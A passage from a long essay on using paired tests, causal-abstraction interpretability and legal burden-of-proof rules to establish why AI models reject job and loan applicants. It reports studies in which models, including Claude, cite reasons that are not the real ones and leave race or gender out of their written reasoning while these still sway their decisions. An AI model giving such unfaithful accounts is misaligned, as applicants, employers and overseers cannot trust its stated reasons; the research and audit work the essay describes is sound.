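How much silence proves depends on how often the model cites a factor that has affected its decision. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that religion changed a particular decision. If the model cites religion in 12.4 per cent of the cases where it matters, and never otherwise, then the probability after finding no mention of religion is

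0.2 × 0.876 / (0.2 × 0.876 + 0.8) = 18 per cent.

The model's failure to mention religion has hardly changed the probability that religion influenced the decision. If the model cited religion in 90 per cent of the cases where it had an influence, the probability would fall to 2.4 per cent. But the investigator can learn how often the model cites religion in such cases only by running paired tests, which already show whether religion affects its decisions.

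People also give reasons that are not the real ones, often sincerely. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when asked why. In a 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people choosing a police chief considered formal education more important when the male candidate had it than when the female candidate did. Claude did something similar with the janitor's income when it judged the same fact by different standards and then cited that fact.

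Juries may infer discrimination from an employer's false explanation. That inference is weaker for a model, because its explanations may also leave out harmless causes, such as a pattern in the answer options or a formal writing style. But a model's decisions are much easier to test. Percy Green could not have McDonnell Douglas reconsider his application as a white man's, whereas an applicant with access to the model can rerun an application with only the race changed. If the decisions differ consistently over many reruns, there is little need to infer the real cause from the false explanation.

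An employer that relayed the model's explanation may answer a claim of pretext by saying it believed the explanation. Many American courts accept this defense if the belief was honest, even if it was mistaken. The defense will be much harder to make if the employer has seen paired tests contradict the model's explanations.

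## Causal abstraction and other evidence from inside the model

Even a complete record of a model's chains of thought contains only what the model wrote. An investigator with white-box access can also read the numbers the network computes while producing its answer, and can change them to see whether the answer changes.

The easiest internal test uses a probe, a small program trained to infer something about the applicant, such as sex, from the network's internal numbers. A successful probe shows that the network holds the information, but not that the decision depends on it. Causal abstraction is a stricter test because the investigator has to predict what will happen when the information changes.

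### From a proposed explanation to a score

Causal abstraction tests whether a simple causal model describes a network by checking whether matching interventions on both have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the general theory. The investigator first proposes a causal model with a few variables and rules that people can understand, and an alignment that matches each variable to some part of the network. The investigator then changes a variable in the causal model, makes the matching change in the network, and compares the two decisions.

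Consider a small network that decides like model B in the segregated town. Let *M* be 1 for applicants outside the protected group and 0 for its members, so *M* = 1 − *G*. The proposed causal model approves an applicant if *I* = 1 and *M* = 1. The network, adapted from an example in Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, calculates two internal numbers,

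*h*₁ = 0.94*I* − 0.34*M* and *h*₂ = 0.34*I* + 0.94*M*,

and approves if their sum exceeds 1.8.

| Income *I* | Outside the group *M* | *h*₁ | *h*₂ | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuses |
| 0 | 1 | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | refuses |
| 1 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | refuses |
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | approves |

The network and the causal model make the same decisions, but the network might reach them differently. Suppose the investigator proposes that *h*₂ holds group membership. An interchange intervention tests this with two files, a base and a source. The investigator runs the network on the source file and records *h*₂, then runs it on the base file with *h*₂ set to the recorded value.

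Suppose the base is a high earner in the group and the source is a low earner outside it. The causal model takes income from the base and group membership from the source, so it approves. In the network, *h*₁ stays at 0.94 and *h*₂ becomes 0.94. The sum is 1.88, so the network also approves.

Now suppose the base is a high earner outside the group and the source is the same as before. Both applicants are outside the group, so the swap should make no difference, and the causal model still approves. But the network's sum falls to 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so it refuses. The proposed alignment is wrong because *h*₂ also carries some information about income.

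Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of tests in which the two decisions agree:

IIA = (1/*N*) × Σ 1[*D*(*b*, *s*) = *C*(*b*, *s*)].

Here *D*(*b*, *s*) is the network's decision on base *b* after copying from source *s*, *C*(*b*, *s*) is the causal model's decision after the same swap, and *N* is the number of tests. The bracket equals 1 when the decisions agree and 0 when they don't.

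The four kinds of applicant make 16 pairs of base and source. The network and the causal model agree on 15 of them, so the accuracy is 94 per cent. But a part of the network that had no effect on the decision would score 75 per cent, because in 12 of the 16 pairs the swap should not change the decision. An expert who reports an accuracy should also report what such a part would score on the same tests.

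### Searching for a subspace

The investigator can get a better result by combining the two internal numbers. Apart from rounding, 0.94*h*₂ − 0.34*h*₁ equals *M*, and 0.94*h*₁ + 0.34*h*₂ equals *I*. If the investigator copies the first combination from the source and keeps the second from the base, the network agrees with the causal model on all 16 pairs. The network did represent group membership as a separate quantity, spread over both numbers.

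Algebra is enough to find the combination here, but a language model's internal state has thousands of numbers at each layer, and nobody knows in advance how the model combines them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for a subspace (a set of weighted combinations of the internal numbers) that carries the proposed variable. The search starts with arbitrary weights and runs interchange interventions on many pairs of files. After each batch, it adjusts the weights to bring the network's outputs closer to the causal model's predictions. The network itself stays unchanged. The investigator then measures accuracy on new pairs.

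Geiger and colleagues tried the search on a small network that takes two pairs of objects and computes whether both pairs match or both differ. The proposed causal model first checks whether each pair matches. The search found subspaces for these two checks with an accuracy of up to 100 per cent, while a search through groups of individual neurons reached about 60 per cent.

Their second experiment is a warning to anyone looking for race or sex in a network, because a subspace that seemed to hold the relation between two words turned out to hold the two words themselves. A language model judged whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, with "taxi" in one and "car" in the other, for example. The search found a subspace that matched the relation with an accuracy of 100 per cent, as in the first experiment. But the researchers could split that subspace into two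 parts, each of which held the identity of one word, with an accuracy of 97 or 98 per cent. When they tried to split the subspace in the network that compared objects, they did no better than chance, so that network did store whether objects matched.

An investigator who finds a subspace for "sex" in a hiring model should likewise try to split it, because it may encode two separate variables, the applicant's first name and college.

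### When neighbourhood always matches group

In the segregated town, everyone outside the group also lives outside the district, so *M* could stand for either fact. If all the test files come from real applicants, the causal model that uses group and the one that uses neighbourhood predict the same decision after every swap. A subspace that scores 100 per cent for group will also score 100 per cent for neighbourhood, so copying it cannot show which one it encodes.

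More test files from the same town won't help. *Causal Abstraction* defines the accuracy as an average over a chosen distribution of interventions, so the accuracy doesn't reflect interventions that the investigator left out. To separate the two explanations, the investigator has to invent a source file with *G* = 0 and *Z* = 1, run it, and copy the internal variable into the run of the refused high earner. The network will approve her if the variable encodes group and refuse her if it encodes neighbourhood.

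But an investigator who is willing to invent such a file can learn almost as much from an ordinary paired test, because changing only *G* in her file shows whether the model uses group. The internal test adds little for a model with separate fields for group and neighbourhood, and an investigator with white-box access could check which fields the calculation uses. Internal tests are more useful for models that read whole CVs, where sex or race may appear in many phrases that nobody can change one at a time.

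### A race subspace in two small models

In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) looked for such a variable in two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma 2B Instruct and Meta's LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct. The models answered yes or no to invented applicants for 20 universities and 40 jobs. Every profile included a name, along with a grade average and the numbers of clubs and recommendation letters for university applicants, or years of experience, a degree and the number of referrals for job applicants. Only the name indicated race, and it was drawn from lists of 100 names each for White, Black, Latino and Asian applicants.

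Gemma admitted White applicants about 15 percentage points more often than Black applicants. LLaMA hired Asian applicants over 25 points more often than White applicants. Telling the models not to discriminate increased the bias or made their decisions useless. In hiring, one such instruction more than doubled Gemma's bias and led LLaMA to accept almost everyone.

The researchers did not write out a full causal model of university admissions. They used the language model's own behaviour as the standard. For each pair of profiles, they asked what the model would decide if the base applicant had the source applicant's name and kept the same qualifications. They then searched for a subspace that would produce the same decision when they copied it from the source run. If *H* is the internal state, the intervention replaces the base state with

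(part of *H*(base) outside the subspace) + (part of *H*(source) inside the subspace).

The best subspaces were at the last word piece of the prompt. In Gemma, they matched the effect of changing the name in 85 per cent of admissions tests and 84 per cent of hiring tests. LLaMA's best result was 74 per cent in one part of the paper and 72 per cent in another. The researchers balanced the tests between yes and no, so guessing would score about 50 per cent.

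These figures support the claim that something inferred from the name affects the decision, and they show roughly where the network represents it. They are weaker evidence that the inferred attribute is race, because a subspace that encoded the class or nationality suggested by a name would pass the same test. The subspaces were also large enough to hold plenty of other information, with 500 of the 2,048 dimensions of Gemma's state and 1,000 of LLaMA's 3,072.

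Nguyen and Tan next tried to remove the bias by replacing the contents of the race subspace with the average over all races, so that this part of the state was the same for every applicant. They measured bias by giving each set of qualifications a name from each of the four groups and taking the standard deviation of the four decisions. The score runs from 0, if race never affects the decision, to 50.

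| Model and task | Bias score before | Bias score after averaging | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, admissions | 13.54 | 5.75 | −57.5% |
| Gemma, hiring | 8.55 | 5.31 | −37.9% |
| LLaMA, admissions | 14.20 | 9.58 | −32.5% |
| LLaMA, hiring | 26.79 | 37.84 | +41.2% |

Averaging the whole state instead of the subspace barely reduced Gemma's bias in admissions and more than tripled it in hiring, so the choice of subspace mattered. But averaging the subspace overcorrected the admissions bias, lowering Gemma's admission rate for White applicants from 62 to 57.5 per cent and raising it for Black applicants from 50 to 63 per cent. Some other interventions brought the bias score to zero by making the model reject everyone, so a report of reduced bias should always include the acceptance rates.

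The subspaces also transferred poorly. Nguyen and Tan found one using admissions profiles written in ordinary sentences, then applied it to the same kind of profile written as a bulleted list. Gemma's acceptance rate fell by 37 points, to almost zero. When the profile stated race outright, averaging the subspace cut the bias sharply, but so did averaging the whole state. In hiring, using the admissions subspace reduced the bias score from 7.28 to 2.67, but deleting a random subspace of the same size reduced it to 3.95, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race. In LLaMA, no transfer gave a useful result.

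An auditor therefore can't find a model's race subspace once and rely on it for every customer. If an employer changes the layout of its prompt, the auditor may need to search again with new test files.

### Editing race and sex out of hiring decisions

A simpler internal edit has worked better on larger models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four open-weight models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. With short, artificial prompts and an instruction against bias, the models treated candidates almost equally. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as a description of the company's culture from its careers page or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates then differed by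 up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. Removing the passages about diversity from the description of Meta's culture made little difference.

Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no mention of race or gender in the biased models' written reasoning. In one setting, Claude 4 Sonnet favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision on 63 résumés there flipped when the demographic signal changed, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

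Karvonen and Marks then edited the open-weight models. They ran a set of invented decision scenarios through each network and averaged the internal states for Black and for White people at every layer. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, and the position of any state along that direction is a single number. During a hiring decision, the edit sets this number to the midpoint between the two groups. If the Black average were 4 and the White average −2, every candidate would get 1. In symbols, the edit replaces a state *v* with

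*v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*,

where *u* is the direction, with length 1, and *b* is the midpoint. The researchers did the same for sex, at every layer and every word.

The edit reduced all the gaps to less than 2.5 points, and most to less than 1. The average acceptance rate in the settings without bias changed by at most 1.8 points. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The edit gives every candidate the same value, so it does not add points for one race, a practice an employer could not defend after *Ames*.

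In another experiment, the researchers replaced the names with a proxy for race, a line about membership of a college's alumni network. The colleges were either historically Black (Howard and Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown and Emory). The open-weight models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit largely removed this preference, although the researchers had derived its directions from a separate dataset unrelated to these colleges.

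Neutralising a direction inside the model can provide a kind of evidence that outcome records and paired tests cannot. *Hazen Paper* distinguishes an employer that uses a permitted factor from one that uses it as a sign of the protected characteristic. If a preference for Morehouse disappears when an investigator neutralises the race direction, the model was probably responding to the college's association with race rather than the quality of its teaching. For this argument to be convincing, the preference should survive when the investigator neutralises unrelated directions. The race direction could also carry other information, such as region or prestige, because the method captures whatever differs on average between the two sets of texts.

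### Internal effects that do not change the decision

Internal tests may also find an effect that doesn't show in the model's decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) studied three open-weight models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They averaged each model's internal states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", subtracted the average for sentences by self-described beginners, and used the difference as a direction for expertise. A person's expertise score is the position of the model's internal state along that direction.

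The researchers checked that the direction affected behaviour. In a hiring task with 111 résumés for an IT job, they pushed the internal state towards expertise or away from it:

| Model | Hired after a push away | Hired with no push | Hired after a push towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

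The expertise scores differed between demographic groups, but Fuentes and Mueller found no significant differences in hiring rates. In a separate test, users asked professional questions and mentioned their sex, race or income. The expertise score again varied with these details, but the reading level of the answers varied with income and hardly at all with sex or race. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of behaviour alone can miss biases inside a model.

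The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has gaps. The paper's discussion of the professional questions describes systematic differences between racial groups, while a caption to the same results reports no significant differences by race or gender. In Llama-3-8B, the rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than the accepted ones, so the score can't be a simple measure of how strongly the model favors a candidate. The pushes may also have been much larger than the shift that a change of name produces, and a large push could change decisions even if that smaller shift contributed to none of them.

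A more direct test would be to run the model on the résumé with a man's name, record the expertise score, and copy that score into the run with a woman's name. If this raised the model's probability of answering "yes" from 30 to 34 per cent, the difference between the two scores would have counted against her, even though "no" was the more likely answer before and after the change.

### Whether a hidden effect is a reason in law

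Suppose that test finds such a shift, but the employer would have rejected the woman anyway. Under the but-for test, her sex is not a cause of the rejection. In British law, the standard from *Nagarajan* is whether the characteristic had a significant influence on the outcome. An internal shift that did not change the outcome would probably not meet it.

The motivating-factor rule for American employers is harder to apply, because Congress wrote it with human motives in mind. Its wording seems to cover a model that lowers a woman's running score because of her sex and then rejects her for having no licence. Her case is like that of the applicant whose score fell from 40 to 30 when the pass mark was 60. The only difference is that her lower score is inside the network, where nobody would normally see it, and there is no obvious reason why that should matter.

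It should matter whether the network uses the information at all. If a probe can read an applicant's sex from the internal state but changing that part of the state doesn't change the model's probability of saying yes, sex played no part. Hu, Li and Gao (2026) similarly hold in *Tracing the Latent Threads* that representations of race are not a problem in themselves, and that bias comes from how a model uses them. They asked three models to guess patients' race from clinical notes that mentioned only a language or a country. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, classified 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. Neurons associated with Asian countries and surnames were active throughout, but altering them corrected fewer of the errors than altering less active neurons associated with explicit words for race. Strong activity in a neuron is therefore poor evidence that the answer depends on it.

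A network might also contain two effects that cancel each other out. Suppose one layer takes three points off every woman's score and a later layer puts them back. A woman's sex has affected the calculation, but she gets the score a man would have had, and it would be strange to call that worse treatment. Under *Bostock*, however, an employer is not excused if the effects cancel only on average, so an auditor who finds an internal effect but no average gap should check the individual files.

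Lending law adds another uncertainty. The CFPB's commentary says that a credit-scoring system may not use sex "as a variable". That rule suits a scoring formula whose variables somebody chose, but a lender could argue that a pattern the network learned is not a variable in this sense. A borrower could reply that the pattern works like an input field, since copying it from one applicant's run into another's changes the decision. The borrower's argument would be strongest for a network like the small one in the town, where a single combination of internal numbers equals group membership.

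### Subspaces that mislead

All this assumes that the network normally uses the subspace that a search finds. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it may not.

Suppose one component of a lender's network holds two numbers, *d* and *p*. The number *d* is 0 for members of the group and 2 for everyone else, but no later part of the network uses it. Later layers do use *p*, and would approve anyone for whom it reached 1, but it is 0 for every applicant. This component therefore never affects a decision.

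A search can still find a combination that seems to carry group membership. Let the investigator copy the sum *d* + *p* from an applicant outside the group into the run of a refused group member, while keeping her own value of the difference *d* − *p*:

| | *d* | *p* | *d* + *p* | *d* − *p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group member, before the swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | refuses |
| Source, outside the group | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
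| Group member, after copying *d* + *p* | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | approves |
| Group member, after copying both numbers | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | refuses |

The swap raises *p* to 1, a value no real applicant produces, and the network approves her. The investigator has created a new route from group to decision and may mistake it for one that was already there.

Makelov and colleagues found this in a real language model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence received something. They found a direction that seemed to encode the order of the names, but it was in a layer that earlier work had found to contribute almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions are probably common in certain layers of language models. They do not reject the method altogether, because they also found a direction for the same information that was supported by further experiments on how the model used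 it.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who include several of the method's inventors, disputed this interpretation in a 2024 reply. They argued that the definition of an illusion was so broad that it would also cover explanations everyone accepts, and that the reported cases resulted largely from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested the search. The disagreement is partly about what it means for a network to "use" a direction. On either view, a successful swap of a subspace is not enough evidence on its own in a discrimination case.

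One check is to compare the effect of copying a learned direction with the effect of copying the component's whole state, as in the last row of the table. Copying the whole state involves no search and cannot create a new combination, and here it leaves the refusal in place. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of separate parts of a state add up to the effect of the whole. If copying everything raises an applicant's score by 1 point and copying a learned direction raises it by 3, copying the rest must lower it by about 2. In a test on film reviews, the learned direction moved the answers of six small models 2 to 4.8 times as far as the whole state did. Most of the excess disappeared when the researchers trained the search to match the network's natural effect instead of rewarding it for the largest possible change. An expert who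 testifies that the "race direction" has an enormous influence on a model's decisions may therefore be measuring an effect that the search produced.

Nguyen and Tan knew from swapping names that their models' decisions depended on the name. A misleading subspace could have led them to the wrong conclusion about where the network held that information, but not about whether the name mattered. They also searched the residual stream, the running state that each layer reads and adds to, where Makelov and colleagues think misleading subspaces are less likely. The risk of error is much greater when a paired test finds no effect and the only evidence of discrimination is an intervention on a subspace.

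### Several explanations for one network

Even without illusions, more than one explanation can pass the test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One task was exclusive or, which means answering yes if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A program can do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking for each of the two acceptable combinations in turn. In a single trained network, they found perfect alignments with two different procedures, and each procedure seemed to be in several places in the network.

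One pragmatic view is that an explanation need not be unique if it predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. This works for some legal questions. If every explanation that fits a hiring model includes the applicant's sex, a court doesn't need to know which is correct. But if one explanation of a lending model uses the borrower's group and another uses the borrower's neighbourhood, the choice between them may decide the case. The lender's expert and the borrower's expert could each present a causal model that fits perfectly, and the court would need a test for which the two models predict different results.

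Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. Distributed alignment search normally allows only linear combinations of the network's internal numbers, that is, sums in which each number has a fixed weight, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues prove that if there is no limit on how complicated the alignment can be, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any procedure perfectly.

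A sufficiently complicated alignment can calculate whatever variable the investigator has in mind, even if the network itself does not. As long as the network's internal state preserves the whole loan file, the alignment can recover the file from that state, calculate the variable, and translate a changed value back into an internal state that produces the desired decision. Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on untrained language models with random weights, where their alignments reached 100 per cent accuracy on the task about two people in a sentence. Given enough freedom in choosing the alignment, an expert could therefore "find" racial discrimination in a network that ignores race, or a lawful credit policy in a network that applies none.

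The proof does not apply to linear alignments. Most researchers use these because they expect networks to store concepts in linear form, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks sometimes don't. A linear search could therefore miss a variable that the network uses, so failing to find race is weak evidence that race played no part in the decision.

The investigator can control the freedom of the search by fixing the permitted kind of alignment and the size of the subspace before seeing any results, and by running the same search on a network with random weights. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran the search on a random network, which had learned nothing about comparing objects. When the network was small, the search could not raise the accuracy above chance. When its internal state was many times larger than its input, the accuracy rose, because a large random network offers more accidental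 patterns to exploit. For a hiring model, an accuracy of 85 per cent would be much stronger evidence if the same search on a random network of the same size reached only 52 per cent than if it reached 80.

### From small models to frontier models

The internal evidence about hiring and lending decisions comes from models far smaller than today's leading ones. Nguyen and Tan's models had 2 and 3 billion parameters, and the largest model Karvonen and Marks edited had 27 billion. Karvonen and Marks tested commercial models only through their inputs and outputs, because the developers do not release the weights.

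Scale alone may not be the main obstacle. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a faster version of distributed alignment search that also learns how large the subspace should be, and applied it to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model. Alpaca had to judge whether an amount of money fell between two limits, a task similar to applying a simple lending rule. The search found internal variables for whether the amount was above the lower limit and whether it was below the upper one. Developers can also change the internal states of their own large models. In 2024 Anthropic amplified an internal pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge and got Claude to bring up the bridge in every conversation. But a deliberate push towards one topic is much easier to confirm than a slight preference between two similar candidates.

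Written reasoning is probably a bigger difficulty, as it is for feature attribution. Nguyen and Tan's models answered with a single word, so the state just before that word contained everything that could affect the answer. A frontier model may write thousands of words before it recommends a candidate, and the applicant's name may have influenced the text many pages earlier. The investigator would have to intervene while the model was writing and then let it continue, which produces different text each time. A single swap would be no more conclusive than a single pair of answers in a paired test, so the investigator would have to repeat it many times for each applicant.

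## How evidence about reasons reaches courts and regulators

A rejected applicant usually has none of this evidence when she first complains. The employer has the records and the prompt, and another company often has the model. Her case may therefore depend on which side loses if nobody can establish why the model rejected her.

### Who has to prove what

In an American disparate treatment case, the worker has the burden of persuading the court throughout. McDonnell Douglas had to state a lawful reason for rejecting Percy Green, but it did not have to prove that this was its true reason, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981). If the worker's and employer's accounts seem equally likely, the employer wins. The main exception is that the employer has to prove a same-decision defence to a motivating-factor claim.

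Disparate impact claims divide the burden of proof differently. The worker has to prove that a particular practice has an unequal effect, and the employer has to prove the business need for it. Even if the employer does so, the worker can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative. Title VII lets a worker challenge a whole decision process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. That could help an applicant who passed through several layers of software and cannot tell which one rejected her.

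EU law shifts the burden of proof earlier, requiring the employer to prove that there was no discrimination once a worker establishes facts from which a court may presume it. The *Danfoss* case of 1989 concerned a Danish manufacturer that paid individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how the company calculated these supplements, and men earned 6.85 per cent more than women on average. The European Court of Justice held that when a pay system completely lacks transparency, and women in a fairly large group earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise the women would have had no effective way to enforce their right to equal pay.

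The Danfoss employees could compare average pay, but a job applicant knows only the outcome of her own application. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice for a software job at a German company, which rejected her both times without an interview or an explanation. In *Meister* (2012), the Court held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything among the facts that raise a presumption of discrimination.

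In the electrician example, the screening model passed half the men and 35 per cent of the women who applied. It rejected a licensed woman, the employer says her skills were a poor match, and the vendor won't explain her score. In an American disparate treatment case, giving that reason is enough for now, and she has to show that it is false or that her sex was the real reason. In an EU court, the pass rates and the secrecy would probably shift the burden of proof to the employer. The employer could meet it with paired tests showing that sex made no difference to her score, together with evidence that fewer of the women had licences. The vendor's assurance that its software ignores sex would probably not be enough. An employer that cannot find out why its own model rejected her would lose. *Danfoss* was about pay, so applying it to a hiring model would extend it, but its reasoning fits an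 opaque score at least as well as an opaque pay supplement.

British law also shifts the burden of proof, but an employer's silence counts against it less. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman who had been turned down for more than thirty other jobs at Royal Mail complained that the company had not called the people who rejected him to testify. The Supreme Court held that he still first had to prove facts pointing to discrimination, and that the tribunal did not have to infer anything from the missing testimony.

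### What applicants can find out in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check suggested she could not afford it. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Neither a formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result.

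That last suggestion amounts to a paired test on the applicant's own file, but the company chooses which change to report. If a lender's model takes ten points off every woman's score, and a woman misses the pass mark by eight, the lender can truthfully tell her that a higher income would have got her the loan, without revealing the deduction for her sex. The applicant would therefore learn more by specifying the change herself and asking what her score would have been with a man's name and title.

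Companies often refuse such requests by citing trade secrets. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A regulator can therefore examine material that is withheld from the applicant.

The right covers only decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. Under the 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies on it heavily. But the right does not apply when a recruiter genuinely considers each file and uses the model's score as one input.

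Article 86 of the EU AI Act fills part of that gap. It applies when a deployer makes a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person signs it off. The Act lists hiring and consumer credit scoring among its high-risk uses. The affected person can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". In a hiring case, the deployer might satisfy this by saying that the model ranked the applicant low and the recruiter followed the ranking, without giving the reasons for the ranking.

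It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. In 2026 the EU agreed to postpone the main rules for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The delay covers the part of the Act that defines and regulates high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different part and appears to have kept its original date, but it relies on the definition of high-risk systems, which does not yet apply.

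### What American rules on automated decisions ask for

Few American rules on automated decisions require a company to give the model's reasons. Apart from the adverse action notices that lenders must send, most require notice or records instead.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | In force; enforcement began in July 2023 | Yearly test results, and notice to candidates |
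| California, civil rights regulations | In force since October 2025 | Records kept for four years |
| California, privacy regulations | In force, but the duties on automated decisions start on 1 January 2027 | Notice, and on request an account of the logic and the outcome |
| Colorado, 2024 AI act | Postponed, then replaced before it took effect | Would have required principal reasons |
| Colorado, replacement law | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Notice, and an explanation after an adverse decision |

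New York City's law covers software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision about hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must calculate selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity each year, and the employer must publish a summary. The published ratios between these rates record only outcomes, so they cannot show whether decisions rested on a licence or a tainted rating, and the law does not forbid a low ratio. Enforcement has also been weak. The city found one problem among 32 companies, but when the state comptroller's auditors rechecked the same companies, they found at least 17 possible violations.

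Under California's civil rights regulations, a company's testing for bias, or its failure to test, can be evidence in a discrimination case. The state's privacy regulations come closer to requiring reasons, because a person will be able to ask how a decision-making technology processed their data to produce its output. They apply only where the technology replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, point out that the privacy regulations also require risk assessments, but that companies send the state only summaries and signed attestations and don't routinely report outcomes by group.

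Colorado's original act would have required deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement drops that duty but keeps a right to learn what part the technology played in an adverse decision, to correct wrong data and to ask for human review. Since January 2026, Illinois's employment statute has made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. It also requires employers to tell workers when they use AI for employment decisions, but an applicant still has to find the discriminatory effect.

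### Getting access to the model

Once an American lawsuit is under way, each side can demand documents and data from the other through discovery. A judge orders disclosure if the material is relevant and worth the burden of producing it. In *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) describe how the company objects that the plaintiff has not shown why she needs access to the model, which she can't show without information that only the company has. Many cases end at this point, before trial.

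Cen and colleagues' clearest examples come from criminal trials that used TrueAllele, a program for matching mixed DNA samples. In *Chubbs* (2015), a Californian court refused the defendant access to the source code because published articles and patents already described the method. In *Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey court allowed access, noting that the program's developer had written six of the seven validation studies. The defence in *Pickett* could also point to a similar program whose code another court had already made public. That code left out some weakly informative data, which overstated the likelihood of guilt, and its documentation did not mention the omission. Cen and colleagues found 24 disputes over TrueAllele's source code, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them.

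A description of a hiring model can be true and still omit an impermissible reason. For example, "The system compares skills with the job posting" would still be true if the model also marked down applicants from women's colleges.

Companies also argue that the software did not make the decision. State Farm, sued over its handling of Black homeowners' insurance claims, admitted using almost two dozen automated tools but said that employees decided each claim individually. If a court accepts this, the model looks less relevant, and the plaintiffs may also lose their class action because no single practice affected them all. Workday makes a similar argument when it says that its customers control their own hiring. But the argument can backfire. UnitedHealth said that its nH Predict model merely guided decisions about care after a hospital stay. Its policies promised that physicians would make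 those decisions, so patients who said that the model had been used to override their physicians could sue for breach of contract.

Cen and colleagues propose a three-step test for judges. The first step asks whether the plaintiff could prove her claim with what she already has, and whether she could prove it with everything the company has. Access is worth discussing only if the answers are no and yes. The second step compares the access she wants with the minimum needed to reproduce the basis of her claim. In a hiring case, that minimum would be the ability to query the model, details of how the employer uses it, such as the prompt, and possibly a sample of applications. Her request passes if

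(benefit of requested access) / (risk of requested access) ≥ (benefit of minimum access) / (risk of minimum access).

The benefit is roughly what equivalent access would cost her some other way. The risk is the company's possible loss, weighted by its likelihood. In the third step, the company can offer a safer substitute that serves her purpose equally well.

Suppose, using invented figures, that query access is worth $500,000 to the plaintiff and exposes the company to an expected loss of $10,000, a ratio of 50. A copy of the model's weights is worth $2 million to her, but the expected loss from a leak is $400,000, so the ratio is only 5 and the request fails. A supervised session, in which her expert runs interchange interventions on the developer's computers, might be worth $1.5 million with an expected loss of $20,000, so the ratio is 75 and the request passes.

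The test is a sensible way to organise the argument, but its figures would be guesses, and the company knows far more than the judge about the risk of a leak. Most plaintiffs mainly need the minimum, which is query access and the employer's prompt, because an expert can use these to run paired tests. The company would also have to keep the version of the model that made the decision, because developers routinely update or retire models.

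Supervised access also has problems. In the *New York Times*'s copyright suit, OpenAI let the news publishers search its training data on two virtual machines. The *Times* said the publishers had spent more than 150 hours on the work when their programs and search results on one machine disappeared. Each side blamed the other for the loss.

The proposal also lets a company keep a model completely secret if it lets the jury assume that the hidden evidence would have hurt the company's case. This is similar to the inference that *Meister* allows, except that in the American version the company would choose it.

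### Whether a court will hear the expert

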